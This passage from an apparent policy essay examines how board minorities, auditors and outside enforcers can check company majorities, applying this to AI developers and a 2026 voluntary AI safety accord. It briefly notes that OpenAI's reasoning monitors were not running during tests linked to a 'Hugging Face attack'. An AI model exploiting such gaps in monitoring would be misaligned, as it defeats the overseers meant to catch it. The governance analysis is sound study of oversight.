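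Pay is a hard test of worker directors' influence because German unions mostly negotiate it outside the company. These directors may have more influence over decisions where their knowledge matters, such as whether to close a plant. Still, the German results suggest that one or two safety advocates on a developer's board would not by themselves change decisions the other directors already agree on.

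An Italian law of 2005 requires every listed company to have at least one director from a list of candidates put forward by minority shareholders who have no connection to those whose list won the most votes. Depending on the company's size, these investors usually need between 0.5% and 4.5% of the shares to submit a list. One director out of nine or ten can't decide much, but a minority list also supplies the chair of a separate body of auditors that supervises the board. Each auditor may inspect the company and demand information from its directors without a majority's permission.

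A minority list can also win control of a board. At Telecom Italia, the French company Vivendi had dominated the board with about 24% of the shares. In May 2018 the hedge fund Elliott, which held less than 10%, proposed a rival list and won ten of the 15 seats with the support of other investors. Six months later, the new majority replaced the chief executive. Vivendi had been like Leech's 30% holder, who dominates only while the other shareholders are scattered.

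Since late 2004, Chinese stock exchanges have required companies to disclose how each independent director votes. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, 2016) uses these records up to 2012 to compare directors on the same board voting on the same proposal, so neither the company nor the proposal could explain the differences. Directors with more of their careers ahead of them and more reputation to protect were more likely to dissent. Directors who dissented went on to receive more outside job opportunities and were less likely to be punished by regulators.

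The dissenting directors' objections worked mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of them and reacted. A safety director at an AI developer who loses a vote in private has no such audience, and OpenAI's safety committee has not published the reasons for its requests to delay models.

### Can a consistent minority persuade the majority?

A minority that can't outvote its colleagues may still change their minds. Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux ran the classic experiment, *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969). They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six women and asked each woman to name the colour aloud. Two of the six were secretly working for the researchers. All six had taken a colour vision test, so the other four could not easily dismiss those two as colour-blind.

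When the two called every slide green, the other four answered "green" 8.4% of the time, or about three slides each. When the two called only 24 of the slides green, the other four did so 1.3% of the time. People who judged the slides without this pressure said "green" 0.25% of the time. Consistency made a large relative difference, but the majority still answered correctly more than nine times in ten. In Solomon Asch's line-length experiments, where a majority gave the wrong answer, the lone participant went along with it about 37% of the time.

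Later research complicates the advice to keep repeating the same thing. In 1974, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a minority could vary its answers and still have influence, if the answers followed a sensible pattern based on the brightness of the slides. In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined the results of nearly 100 experiments and found that minorities that seemed consistent had more influence, but that minorities' effect appeared mostly in private answers and on related questions, and less in public agreement. Moscovici reported in 1980 that a minority could change what people saw, but Robin Martin's 1998 replication attempts did not support that result.

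Nobody in these experiments lost money by agreeing with the minority, but a director who comes to share a colleague's worry about a model has to say so in front of a chief executive who wants to release the model. An anonymous first vote might reveal support that directors would not express in open discussion.

### From a seat to control

To stop a dangerous release, a minority must hear of it in time, hold a right that can decide the outcome, be willing to use that right, get others to comply, and keep the right after the majority objects. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the minority succeeds 59% of the time. If its chance of hearing in time is only 20%, its overall chance falls to 13%, and even certain success at every other step would raise that only to 20%. Seven conditions make these steps more likely to succeed.

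The minority needs a right to appoint decision-makers or approve decisions. OpenAI's safety committee has an approval right and has twice got a model delayed. The company's well-being council could only advise, and OpenAI carried on with the erotic mode after the council objected. A formal right is not always enough, though. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back.

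When the default is delay, nothing happens until the minority is satisfied. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The official in charge, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The application was still pending when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so new drugs now need the agency's approval.

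The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger shows how managers can reverse a default under pressure. NASA's contractors were supposed to show that a launch was safe. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A default for delay therefore needs someone outside the chain of command to decide when the evidence is good enough.

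Early information and independent staff matter because managers otherwise decide what the minority knows. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, too late to request anything before the launch. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, had studied Taser drones closely, but it had no veto and couldn't stop the chief executive from announcing a far larger plan.

A guardian is also more likely to object if managers can't cut their pay or remove them. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016) that independent directors in China were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, and shortly before they left themselves. Formal independence may achieve less, since the proportion of independent directors on American boards made no detectable difference to whether those boards acted on shareholder votes. The Chinese evidence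 on careers also suggests that guardians do better when they can gain from a reputation for honesty than when they have nothing at stake.

Rights last longer if the majority can't easily change them. Google could drop its weapons pledge without anyone's consent, but German law gives workers board seats that shareholders can't vote to abolish. A growing German company can sometimes avoid this law by converting into a "European company", a legal form that usually keeps worker representation at the level it had on conversion. If it converts before it has 2,000 employees, it may never have to give workers half the seats. Rules that are hard to change can also protect whoever is already in control, as at SpaceX, where they make it nearly impossible for outside shareholders to remove Elon Musk.

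Allies who can do damage are most valuable to a minority with few formal rights. Engine No. 1 won its seats because large fund managers voted for its candidates, but those managers have since stopped supporting most such campaigns. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees and Microsoft could do more damage than the board could, and they were on Altman's side. Kelsey didn't need powerful allies, because the law let her stop the approval clock on her own.

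### Outside enforcement and the December audits

Finally, a minority needs an outside enforcer, because a majority that controls a company can also decide whether to honour its promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped keep OpenAI under nonprofit control in 2025, using the authority that charity law gave them over the nonprofit. So far, the federal government has relied on AI companies' promises about their internal safety work.

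On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

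The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Each must also announce by then how it will implement its technical controls, and must have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance by that January date.

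All of this remains voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet tested anything. None of the four layers gives the auditor power to stop a release.

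Each company also chooses its own auditor. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing, as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*. Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave the most serious risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but good evidence supports the concern.

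*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of a reform to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

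The six AI companies could copy most of that design without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors and recheck a sample of the audits. Model tests are harder to repeat than smoke measurements because experts disagree about what a safe result looks like. But a second team could at least confirm that a company's monitors were running. OpenAI's monitors for reading its models' reasoning were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

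Even a voluntary audit could help a minority on the board. If the auditor reports directly to a committee of independent directors, the directors learn about failures that managers might leave out of their own reports. At OpenAI, the safety committee could then use its power to delay a model's release. At Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders' votes decide who sits on the board, so the members of such a committee would owe their seats to the people they might have to oppose.

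Some of these promises may become enforceable in other ways. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois already requires safety audits, that California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent evaluation. The accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time". A company that falsely advertised an audit could also face a claim for deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission is one agency that could bring such a claim. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines.
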